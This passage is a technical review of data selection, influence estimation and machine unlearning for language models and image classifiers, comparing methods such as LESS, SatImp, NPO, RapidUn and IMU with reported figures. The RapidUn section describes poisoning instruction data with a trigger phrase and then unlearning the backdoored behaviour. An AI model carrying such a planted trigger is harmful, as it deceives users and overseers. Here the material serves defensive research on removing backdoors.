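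But lower loss did not always mean better answers. In the closest band, selection with a small text-embedding model gave higher test performance than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the target examples. When Nayak and colleagues selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from the whole pool, LESS did best on three of the five tasks. Its advantage generally shrank as they selected more examples, and random selection became competitive. With a different pool, the text representations matched or beat LESS.

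These comparisons use equal numbers of training examples but ignore the compute needed to choose them. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) counted the compute for both selection and training in more than 600 fine-tuning runs, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Computing an example's gradient takes about three times as much compute as a forward pass, roughly the same as training on the example. Scoring the whole pool by gradient with the model to be trained therefore takes about as much compute as training on the whole pool once.

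Yin and Rush found that perplexity and gradient methods were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget, while BM25 and small embedding models did better. They estimate that selecting by perplexity is worthwhile only if the model being trained is about five times as large as the one computing the scores, and selecting by gradients only if it is about ten times as large. Storing gradients and reusing them for many tasks also reduces the compute needed per task. Small models can often do the scoring. In the rewriting experiment, the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking was generally still much more effective than random selection when used for the other three models.

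### Length, format and wording

Gradient scores also depend on features of the text that have little to do with its value, such as length. A response's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel out. If they were unrelated and equal in size, the average over 400 tokens would be a tenth as large as the average over 4. Dot products therefore favour short responses. Xia and colleagues found that this made the selected data markedly worse, so they used cosine similarity instead.

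Wording is harder to correct for. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote the same target examples in five formats that differed only in details such as the introductory instruction or the use of "Query" for "Question". They selected 5% of the pool with each format. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, LESS selections for Llama-2-7B made with two different formats typically shared only about 37% of their examples.

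Their correction uses the gradients from a single layer. For each layer $l$, they measure the average size of the update, $\mu_l$, and how much the update varies between formats, $\sigma_l$. After putting both on a common scale across layers, they choose the layer with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_l - 0.7\,\hat\sigma_l$$

This always turned out to be near the middle of the network. They then combine the gradient ranking with a ranking by text similarity:

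$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1-\beta}{60 + R_{\text{grad}}(x)} + \frac{\beta}{60 + R_{\text{text}}(x)}$$

where $R$ is the example's position in each ranking. The weight $\beta$ is smaller when the gradients distinguish the target examples clearly despite changes of format.

Gu and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples they shared divided by the number that appeared in either one. Averaged over five tasks, the correction raised the overlap from 48% with LESS to 58% for Llama-2-7B, and from 40% to 49% for Qwen3-4B. The next table shows each method's average test score minus that of random selection, in points. The loss ratio is the loss on a response given its instruction, divided by the loss on the response alone.

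| Selection rule | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss ratio | −2.08 | +0.01 |
| Text similarity | +0.62 | +0.11 |
| LESS | +0.66 | +0.61 |
| Corrected gradients with text similarity | +2.11 | +1.04 |
| All the data | +2.48 | −1.12 |

A method can rank examples consistently and still select poorly. The loss ratio ignores the target examples, so changing their format cannot affect its ranking, yet it did worst on Llama-2-7B. Part of the corrected method's lead depends on the factor of 0.7, which Gu and colleagues chose using TyDiQA, one of the five tests. With the other values they tried, the average gain for Llama-2-7B was between 1.0 and 1.3 points.

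The method took 21 GPU-hours, compared with 74 for LESS. Nearly all of the reduction came from using one checkpoint instead of four, rather than from using a single layer.

LESS did much worse here than in the original experiments. It scored slightly below random selection on MMLU and BBH, with the same base model and 5% share as in those experiments but a somewhat different pool and training settings. Gains of a few points may therefore not carry over to a new pool.

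### From relevant examples to better models

More accurate influence estimates do not always produce better models, which suggests that inaccuracy is not the main obstacle. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show this in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*. They trained image classifiers on five data sets with real labelling mistakes, deleted the 5% of images that each method scored as most harmful, and retrained.

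| Score used for deletion | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 80.9% |
| EK-FAC | 81.3% |
| Gradient dot product, final model | 82.3% |
| Squared size of the image's own gradient | 82.5% |
| Gradient dot product, averaged over five perturbed models | 82.9% |

EK-FAC usually predicts the behaviour of retrained models better than a plain dot product, but it was less useful for choosing what to delete. On the data set with 40% wrong labels, deleting the images selected with EK-FAC lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 83.3%. Choosing images by the size of their own gradients worked well without using any validation images. Gradient size tends to grow with loss, so deleting the images with the highest loss might have worked nearly as well, but the main comparison didn't include that or random deletion.

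A method can also accurately estimate the wrong quantity. LESS gradients predicted the loss on target examples well, but engineers usually care about whether the model's answers are correct. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) therefore scores examples by their influence on correctness.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS, like other methods that add up individual scores, ignores overlap between examples. Its selection rule can also fill the training set with matches for only a few target examples. Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS gradients but picked the best remaining match for each target example in turn. This did better with small training sets, so the selection method can affect the quality of the model even when the influence estimates are the same.

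Redundancy may also explain why deletion often fails to remove a habit. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee used many attribution methods to find fine-tuning examples behind broad habits of OLMo models, such as using bold text or telling people that their feelings are valid. Filtering out these examples and retraining had little effect on most of the habits.

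The bold-text result is uncertain. In a comment on Rosser and Lee's post, a reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help. The reader also measured a rate of 69% in the base model, compared with 29% in the original experiment and 96% after fine-tuning. If the 69% figure is right, much of the habit existed before fine-tuning, and filtering the fine-tuning data could not be expected to remove it.

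The right intervention depends on what is wrong with the examples. Deleting a mislabelled image removes a false signal, and the model can still learn the class from the correctly labelled images. But if thousands of responses share an unwanted habit, the model can still learn it after one of them is deleted. Rewriting the responses can work better because it gives the model examples of the desired behaviour, but someone has to know what the new responses should say.

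## Language-model unlearning: weights from loss and weights from influence

Someone who wants a language model to forget a text often has no better response to train it on instead. Most unlearning methods therefore train the finished model to predict the unwanted text less well. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each example or token. Researchers have based these weights on the model's current loss, on estimated influence, and on the damage that forgetting a token would do to what the model should keep.

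### Gradient ascent and text that is already forgotten

The basic objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its response and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the retain set. Minimising the first part raises the loss on the forget set, and minimising the second holds down the loss on the retain set. Without the second part, this is plain gradient ascent.

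In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe gradient ascent as roughly reversing the training steps that taught the model the text. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that ascent is not the inverse of training. The original steps also averaged in the gradients of many other examples, computed at earlier values of the model's parameters.

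Ascent also has no natural stopping point. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace this to the gradient of a token's log-probability:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor $1/p$ grows as the token becomes less likely, while the gradient $\nabla p$ shrinks, so their product neither explodes nor vanishes. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Ascent lowers the correct token's logit at a rate proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and 0.999 at $p = 0.001$. Uniform ascent therefore lowers the logits fastest for tokens the model has already forgotten. It can continue indefinitely because the loss has no upper limit, as *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes.

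In the bus example, two ascent steps on an "early" sentence overshot the retrained model. The slope grew from 5 to 12 during those steps, so a third step would move $p$ past 1 and leave no probability for "early".

Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on facts about all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. With plain ascent, the model briefly became more like one retrained without the forgotten authors. Its general performance soon dropped to zero, and it produced gibberish. Their own method, NPO, multiplies the gradient for each response by

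$$\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta + p_0^\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the response's probability before unlearning. The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it is down to 0.18 by the time the response is a tenth as likely as before. Wang and colleagues weight each token by a power of its own probability, $p^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ this cancels the factor $1/p$ exactly.

### SatImp

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, distinguish two reasons for giving a token more weight, saturation and importance. Weighting by saturation gives more weight to tokens the model has not yet forgotten, and lowers that weight as the tokens become less likely. Weighting by importance gives more weight to tokens that carry the content, such as the name of a university in an answer about someone's education.

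To test importance separately, they marked the important tokens in TOFU by hand and gave them a weight of 0.7, with 0.3 for the rest. For saturation, they used a weight of $p/(p+1)$. The table shows extraction strength after forgetting 1% of the authors in TOFU. Extraction strength is higher when the model can complete an answer from a shorter opening, and it should be high for the retain set and low for the forget set.

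| Weights | Phi-1.5, retain | Phi-1.5, forget | Llama-2-7B, retain | Llama-2-7B, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Both multiplied | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that saturation helps more than importance and that combining them helps further. Saturation also did better in comparisons of simplified versions of the two criteria over a range of settings. They describe saturation as better at retention and importance as better at forgetting, but the figures in the table show the opposite, so the advantage of saturation is less clear than their summary suggests.

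Marking tokens by hand is slow, but the marked tokens tended to have low probabilities. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with a power of $1-p$, and saturation with a power of $p$. Their method, SatImp, multiplies the two:

$$w = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$$

The main experiments use $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, so the weight is highest at $p = 5/6$. The next table compares the resulting push on a token's logit with the push from plain ascent.

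| Token's current probability | Push, plain ascent | SatImp weight | Push, SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |

The probability in this formula is the current one, and it changes with every step. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 shows that the model has mostly stopped predicting the token, so the push can stop. It doesn't show whether the model learned the token from the forget set in the first place. In the flight sentence, "been" had a probability of 0.95 and "KX417" one of 0.60. SatImp would give "been" the slightly larger weight, 0.039 against 0.031, although almost any model would predict it. (The flight number would still get the larger overall push because its gradient is steeper.)

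When Yang and colleagues unlearned 10% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, with a retain term in every method, the results were:

| Method | Extraction strength, retain | Extraction strength, forget | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.853 | 0.861 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.210 | 0.000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| NPO | 0.642 | 0.095 | 0.016 |
| Weight $p^\beta$ | 0.647 | 0.003 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
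| SatImp | 0.667 | 0.015 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

SatImp kept more of what it should keep than the other methods compared and forgot nearly everything it should forget, but its forget quality was no better than that of a model that had unlearned nothing. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model's answers and those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors, so a low value means the two models are easy to tell apart.

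Yang and colleagues don't use this measure, arguing that a model can unlearn very well and still score low on it. Wang and colleagues explicitly choose "full removal", which erases the targeted knowledge as far as possible, over "influence removal", which makes the model behave as if it had never trained on the data. Full removal is a sensible aim for dangerous knowledge, but a good result on it doesn't show that the method undid what the forget set contributed, since a model retrained without that set can still guess part of an answer.

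Fully removing the targeted knowledge can also remove much of a model's general knowledge. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, SatImp lowered biology accuracy from 65% to 25%. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 59% to 32%. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

### Learned token importance

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, choose tokens by asking whether forgetting them conflicts with the retain set. Let $R(\theta)$ be the total loss on the retain set, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_i(\theta)$ the objective that rewards forgetting token $i$, and $\ell^{\min}$ the lowest value that objective can take. The conflict for the token is

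$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta\left[R(\theta) - R^* + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell^{\min}\right]$$

The conflict is zero if some model can suppress the token and still do as well as possible on the retain set. This should be true of an invented author's birthplace but not of "been" after "has", because any model that stopped predicting "been" there would also do worse on the retain set.

Computing this for each token would take a separate optimisation. Yüce and colleagues instead learn the token weights during unlearning, by alternating between two updates:

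1. Fix the weights, and update the model to forget the heavily weighted tokens while keeping its performance on the retain set.
2. Fix the model, and update the weights to reduce the same combined loss.

A token's weight is a simple function of the model's activations at that token. Extra terms push the weights towards 0 or 1 and keep their average near a chosen budget, so the method can't avoid the conflict by selecting nothing. The ideal version of this procedure provably selects only the tokens to forget if there is a clean gap in conflict between them and the rest, but real text may not have such a gap.

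Their tests separate the two uses of likelihood in SatImp, saturation and importance. They used AUC, for which guessing gives 50%, to measure how well several scores matched existing labels of which TOFU tokens carry the information to be forgotten. Ranking tokens by high probability, as saturation does, got 33%. Importance, which favours low-probability tokens, got about 67%, and the learned weights got 75%. Methods that compared the predictions of auxiliary models got between 54% and 63%.

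But saturation was very useful for another purpose. The next table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model made to forget 10% of the authors. The score is the percentage reduction in correct answers about forgotten authors, minus the percentage reduction for retained ones. An LLM judged the answers to several wordings of each question, and only the worst result counted. In the saturated loss, each token's log-probability is multiplied by $p^\beta$.

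| Token weights | Forget loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labels | Plain ascent | 39.5 |
| None | Saturated | 41.5 |
| Existing labels | Saturated | 86.2 |
| SatImp | Saturated | 60.7 |
| Learned | Plain ascent | 27.2 |
| Learned | Saturated | 58.5 |
| Learned | Saturated, modified | 78.1 |

When the right tokens were already marked, adding saturation more than doubled the score. Likelihood was thus very useful for deciding when to stop, though it was poor at identifying which tokens to forget.

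The learned weights identified the labelled tokens more accurately than SatImp's criterion did, but with an ordinary saturated loss they scored slightly lower on unlearning. They scored higher only after Yüce and colleagues also put the learned weight into the exponent of $p^\beta$, which weakens the update on tokens whose status is uncertain.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 91.7, compared with 75.6 for SatImp and 85.9 for RMU, an older method that alters the model's internal representations. On a benchmark about real public figures, it scored 58.7 and SatImp scored 48.0. Each score comes from a single run. Yüce and colleagues also found that some older methods, including RMU, did much better than previously reported once properly tuned, so small differences between published methods may mostly reflect tuning.

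Conflict with retention differs from contribution, but in one respect it is closer to contribution than likelihood is. If a fact also appears in the retain set, suppressing it causes a conflict, so the method should leave it alone, and a model retrained without the forget set would also know the fact. The two quantities differ when the model learned a fact from data in neither set. Forgetting the fact then causes no conflict, even though removing the forget set would not have removed it. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) tries to measure the forget set's role more directly, by comparing the model's predictions with and without access to it.

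### RapidUn

The weights can also come from influence estimates. In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned models on instruction data. They had poisoned about 10% of the examples by adding a trigger phrase and replacing the response with unrelated science fiction. They then gave the unlearning methods about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples as a forget set and 120 clean ones as a retain set.

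RapidUn uses a gradient-based method to estimate how much each of these examples influences every other one. It then averages the estimates into four scores:

- $FF_i$, the influence of forget example $i$ on the forget set
- $FR_i$, the influence of forget example $i$ on the retain set
- $RR_j$, the influence of retain example $j$ on the retain set
- $RF_j$, the influence of retain example $j$ on the forget set

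With the default settings, the combined scores are

$$S_i = FF_i - FR_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_j = RR_j - RF_j$$

A forget example gets a high score if it supports the other poisoned examples but not the clean ones. Unlearning it should then remove the bad behaviour with little damage.

In the poisoning experiments, Zhao and colleagues also subtract versions of these scores computed only on the poisoned answers' tokens. For forget examples, this subtracts the influence of one poisoned answer on another, which partly cancels $FF_i$. This is puzzling because examples whose poisoned answers reinforce each other seem to need the most unlearning.

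To turn scores into weights, RapidUn subtracts the set's median from each score and divides by a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. It then divides by a temperature (0.7 for forget examples, 1.2 for retain examples), takes the exponential, limits the result to between 0.2 and 3, and rescales the weights to average 1. Before the rescaling, a forget example one unit of spread above the median reaches the cap of 3, and one a unit below the median gets a weight of 0.24. The weights then stay fixed during gradient ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set.

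The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that still produced the poisoned behaviour in Llama-3-8B. LoReUn is an existing method that weights the forget examples by their loss.

| Method | Triggers used in training | New triggers | Perplexity on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 84.4 | 46.2 | 50.5 |
| Ascent and descent, equal weights | 25.3 | 13.2 | 45.3 |
| LoReUn | 21.4 | 12.5 | 44.9 |
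| RapidUn | 15.3 | 9.6 | 44.6 |
| Retrained without poisoned examples | 5.0 | 4.5 | 30.6 |

RapidUn's advantage over LoReUn was larger on Mistral-7B, with 22% against 41% on the triggers used in training. But the two methods differ in more than the source of their weights, since LoReUn treats all retain examples equally. In an appendix experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced only the scores in RapidUn.

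| Score used for weights | Triggers used in training | New triggers | Perplexity on clean text | Relative compute for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 15.4 | 9.7 | 44.6 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 16.8 | 11.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient size | 17.4 | 11.9 | 45.2 | 1.2 |
| Text similarity | 18.5 | 13.8 | 44.4 | 0.2 |
| Random | 25.8 | 15.3 | 45.9 | 0.2 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of loss and influence as signals for unlearning, and the difference is small. Weighting by loss achieved most of the improvement over random weights, with less than a third of the compute. Weighting by influence was better on all three measures, but by only 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points on the triggers, and RapidUn's results varied by about 1 and 2 points between random seeds. Most of RapidUn's lead over LoReUn therefore seems to come from the rest of the procedure. For instance, weighting the retain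 examples mainly protected performance on clean text. When only the forget examples had unequal weights, perplexity rose to 46.7.

RapidUn also removed much less of the poisoned behaviour than retraining did. On a larger data set, it reduced the behaviour on known triggers by 29 percentage points in 8 minutes, while retraining reduced it by 97 points in 10 hours. However, the retrained model does not show the effect of removing the forget set alone, because it was trained without any of the 799 poisoned examples and the forget set contained only 40 of them. A model retrained without just those 40 would still have trained on the other 759 and would probably be about as badly poisoned as before. RapidUn was therefore generalising from a few examples to remove a behaviour, which is useful but goes well beyond undoing what those examples contributed.

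On TOFU, when the model had to forget 5% of the authors in the dataset, RapidUn scored 0.53 for forget quality, compared with 0.45 for LoReUn and 0.13 for equal weights, so its answers were statistically hard to tell apart from those of a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues did not compare RapidUn with SatImp, and they state that their experiments do not establish equivalence to full retraining.

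### Using unlearning to measure influence

Unlearning can also be used to estimate influence. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) introduced UnTrac, which unlearns one training data set by gradient ascent and measures how much the loss on a test set changes. This takes a separate run for each training set, so the paper also proposed an inverse version that unlearns the test set once and measures the change in loss on each training set.

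The approximation behind TracIn relates the two versions. In it, the effect of a small step depends on the dot product of two gradients, which stays the same when the training example and the query are swapped. This symmetry holds only for small steps, and the inverse version became less accurate when Isonuma and Titov continued the unlearning for too long.

They tested both versions on a language model with 125 million parameters and eight pretraining data sets of equal size. To find the true effects, they retrained the model without each data set in turn, for the same number of steps. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true effects on the loss for three kinds of unwanted text.

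| Method | Toxic language | Biased sentences | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Influence function | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac, inverse | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The unlearning methods did best overall, but their results depended on how the gradient ascent was done. UnTrac's correlation on toxic language was 0.42 with the Adam optimiser and −0.15 with ordinary gradient ascent. Isonuma and Titov chose the settings using the toxic-language results, so the other two columns are the fairer test. With only eight data sets, all these correlations are imprecise.

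Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, extended the inverse version to single passages. They take a text the model has generated and make two altered copies of the model, one after ten steps of ascent on the text and one after ten steps of descent. Each step moves parameters less if the training data depend on them heavily. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies:

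$$\left|\ell(z;\theta_{\text{descent}}) - \ell(z;\theta_{\text{ascent}})\right|$$

UnTrac and this bidirectional method both use a change in loss, so the level of the loss cancels out. A passage full of unpredictable serial numbers has a high loss under both copies of the model, so it gets a low score unless learning or unlearning the generated text affects how well the model predicts the passage.

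To test the scores, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured the relative change in the generated text's probability. For small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts, training on the ten highest-ranked passages changed the probability by 78% on average, compared with 57% for passages chosen by BM25 and 9% for TrackStar or random passages. BM25 did better when they used only the top passage. With the top three passages, combining ascent and descent changed the probability by 101%, compared with 83% for ascent alone.

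That test measures the effect of further training. Berdoz and colleagues also tested removal, by retraining a model on books without the 20 to 100 passages ranked highest for each of four generated texts. This raised the loss on those texts more than removing passages chosen by the other methods did. The result is encouraging, but four texts is a very small sample. Because the method ranks passages by absolute value, a passage that made the text less likely can rank as highly as one that made it more likely. Each query also requires two passes over the entire training data, which is impractical for a large language model.

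### What a higher loss leaves untested

Researchers also use loss to judge whether unlearning has worked. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) describes the simplest test, which checks whether the loss on the forget set has risen above a threshold. Gradient ascent maximises that loss directly, so passing the test shows little more than that the optimiser worked.

A threshold also doesn't show how high the loss should be. When one of the two "early" bus sentences is forgotten, the retrained model's loss on it is 2.20, up from 1.61. A loss of 10 would pass any reasonable threshold but be far too high. A model that produces gibberish would also pass, so researchers measure performance on other text too.

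High loss on one wording of a fact is weak evidence of high loss on other wordings. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that testing each fact with a single question can greatly overestimate how much a model has forgotten, so it counts the worst result over paraphrases and different contexts. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared 16 measures of unlearning and found that extraction strength, which Yang and colleagues used, was among the most reliable. Even a reliable measure of remaining knowledge needs a target value, which for influence removal comes from a retrained model. Some recent work, such as *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), reports results for a retrained model alongside those for the unlearned ones.

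Unlearning may also suppress knowledge but leave it easy to restore. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten text and found that those treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered it. Such tests need care. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of them put so much new information into the model that they teach it the knowledge again. A model retrained without the text provides a control, since it has to learn the text for the first time. In the fine-tuning test, the method proposed in *De-attribute to Forget* resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but not as well as the retrained model.

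## Deletion requests for image classifiers: which examples need unlearning

When a company deletes 5,000 photographs from a training set and retrains its classifier, the new model usually still classifies most of them correctly. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that if the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model's expected accuracy on it equals its accuracy on test images, because it has trained on neither. On CIFAR-10, retrained networks classified 94.8% of the forgotten images and 94.4% of the test images correctly. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 20% on both the forgotten images and all other images, far below the retrained networks' accuracy.

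The images vary widely around that average. A retrained network will usually still classify an image correctly if its memorisation score is near 0, but misclassify it if the score is near 1. An unlearning method that treats all 5,000 images alike will therefore unlearn some too strongly and others too weakly. One remedy is not to unlearn the images that hardly matter, and another is to unlearn some images more strongly than others.

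### Skipping images with little influence

Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, test the first remedy. Their procedure works with any unlearning method:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example on the finished model.
2. Mark the lowest-scoring share of them.
3. Drop the marked examples from the forget set, and optionally from the retain set, on which many unlearning methods also train.
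4. Run the unlearning method on the examples that remain.

They compared three scores: Koh and Liang's influence function, the gradient matching from LESS, and the size of each example's own gradient early in training. For the first two, they measured either an example's influence on test examples or its self-influence. They then retrained networks without the lowest-ranked images and checked whether the new networks could still classify them. LESS with self-influence generally did best. With it, they could leave out about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and lose almost no accuracy on them. Many of the lowest-ranked images showed planes, cars, ships and trucks, which are probably easy to learn from other examples.

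Gradient size did better than either method based on test examples, and it needs almost no extra compute if the developer records it during training. Early training loss might also have worked fairly well, since it is linked to gradient size.

Which images get skipped often depends heavily on the choice of score. Kleiman and colleagues compared the 14,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-100 images under the influence function and under LESS. The images on both lists made up 21% of those on either list, compared with about 16% for two random lists of that length.

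The time saved depends on which sets shrink.

| Deletion request | Sets reduced | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Individual CIFAR-10 images | Forget and retain | Up to about 50% |
| A whole CIFAR-10 class | Forget | 14% |
| A CIFAR-100 subclass | Forget | 3.5% |

These figures exclude the time spent computing the scores. Estimating every CIFAR-10 image's influence on test images took about seven hours on one H100 GPU, while skipping saved about 20 seconds per class deletion. If the hardware was similar, a company would need to handle about 1,260 such requests to recover the time. Recording gradient sizes during training avoids this problem, but is impossible for a model that someone else has already trained.

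Kleiman and colleagues also compared the unlearned models with retrained ones, using a metric from a 2023 unlearning competition. For each forgotten image, the metric measures how easily one can tell the two kinds of model apart from their outputs. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.019 for the full forget set and 0.021 after skipping images in the lowest 60% of the ranking, a difference within the noise. Most membership inference attacks also gave similar results with and without skipping.

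This is good evidence that skipping did little harm, but it isn't evidence that the result matched retraining. One attack, which combined several features of the network's output, distinguished forgotten images from test images with 96% accuracy whether or not the method skipped any. For a random forget set, no attack should do much better than 50% on a retrained network. The unlearning method itself seems to have left clear traces, which would make any further harm from skipping hard to detect.

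The share of examples that unlearning can safely skip also varies between datasets. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, and far fewer of them could be skipped before performance suffered. Kleiman and colleagues suggest starting with the lowest 4% and increasing the share while checking the results.

### Groups of low-influence images

Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates could each have little influence individually but a lot together, like the two copies of (15, 9) in the straight-line fit. If a deletion request covered both copies, a rule based on individual scores might skip both.

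Deleting a whole class is the extreme case. One photograph of a plane may matter little because thousands of others show much the same thing, but together they are the network's only source for the class. When Kleiman and colleagues skipped low-influence images during class deletion, accuracy on the class still fell to zero. Unlearning the remaining images of the class evidently also changed the network's answers on the skipped ones, which means that the skipped images did contribute as a group. If a request covers a few near-copies of one unusual photograph and the method skips them all, unlearning the rest of the forget set would not remove their effect.

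A similarity check could prevent this. Kleiman and colleagues also tried skipping an image in the forget set only if a similar image would stay in the retain set. In a test with 500 CIFAR-10 images, retrained networks classified the removed images more accurately when they had been selected by influence rather than by similarity. But the similarity rule directly checks that a substitute will remain, which an individual influence score cannot do. Skipping an image only if it passes both tests would be safer than using either test alone.

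A legal duty to delete a photograph may not depend on how much it influenced the model. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the right to be forgotten in EU data protection law as requiring companies to remove data from models on request. On that reading, a company could not refuse a request on the grounds that the photograph made little difference. It might argue that its model already behaves like one retrained without the photograph, but it would need evidence about the specific photographs in the request rather than a benchmark average.

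### Learning speed and the difficulty of unlearning

If quickly learned images were also easy to unlearn, a developer could plan for deletion using records from training. Pan, Ying and colleagues tested this in a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*. For a training example $z$, they define

$$\text{learnability}(z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\nabla \ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla \ell(z;\theta_0)$$

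$$\text{forgettability}(z) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial z} \right\rVert^{-1}$$

where $\theta_0$ are the starting parameters, $\theta_t$ those after step $t$ and $\theta^*$ the final ones. The learnability score uses the alignment of gradients, not the loss itself. If the network fits an example quickly, its gradient soon shrinks and the score stays near zero. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way as at the start, the score becomes strongly negative.

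An example has low forgettability when removing it would move the parameters a long way. Pan and colleagues estimate that movement as $\lVert H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\theta^*) \rVert$, which is the influence function without a query. This estimate therefore counts all parameter movement, including movement that doesn't affect any output of interest.

An example's learnability correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the number of steps needed to unlearn it. Across 60 runs, using networks for CIFAR-10, MNIST and film reviews, most rank correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. How quickly a network learned an example is therefore a poor predictor of how long the example will take to unlearn.

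Pan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the examples easiest to fit are often the hardest to delete. Correlations this weak don't support that conclusion, and another of their results is evidence against it. On CIFAR-10, examples associated with high loss curvature tended to be both harder to learn (a correlation of −0.42 with learnability) and harder to forget (0.57 with the difficulty of forgetting).

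They also propose a training method that penalises large differences in sensitivity between examples, and differences between the learning and forgetting scores. On CIFAR-10, this method cut unlearning time from 3.8 seconds to 1.0 with almost no change in accuracy, but made training 7.6% longer. Their guarantees assume that the loss is strongly convex near the solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. The reported times are also puzzling, because they give 12.7 seconds for retraining from scratch, and making 200 passes through the data in that time would mean processing more than 700,000 images a second on a laptop.

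### Input sensitivity and IMU

To unlearn some images more strongly than others, a method needs a way to measure each image's contribution from the trained network. In *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024), Cheng, Huang and colleagues proposed using input sensitivity, which is how much the network's output changes when the image changes slightly. They argue that each training step on an image makes the network more sensitive to that image, while training on other images adds relatively little. Their method unlearns an image by making the score for its correct class less sensitive to changes in the image, relative to the scores for other classes.

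In the test, sensitivity to the training images rose from about $10^{-4}$ before training to about $10^3$ afterwards. That rise alone is weak evidence, because training could also make a network more sensitive to images it has never seen. The measure cannot work for every model. In the straight-line fit, sensitivity to the input is the line's slope, which is the same at all five points, even though one point affects the fit far more than the others.

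IMU, the method from Fan and colleagues, uses an influence function instead. It treats the forget set as the query and estimates how much the loss on that set would rise if image $i$ had not been in the training data:

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L_f^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i\right)$$

Here $L_f$ is the average loss on the forget set, $N$ is the number of training images, and all derivatives are with respect to the last layer only. IMU takes the square root of each $w_i$, so that a few extreme values don't dominate, and scales the results to add up to 1. It then performs gradient ascent on the last layer with these weights. By default, it computes the weights once at the start and uses only the forget set to approximate the Hessian, so it doesn't need the retain set.

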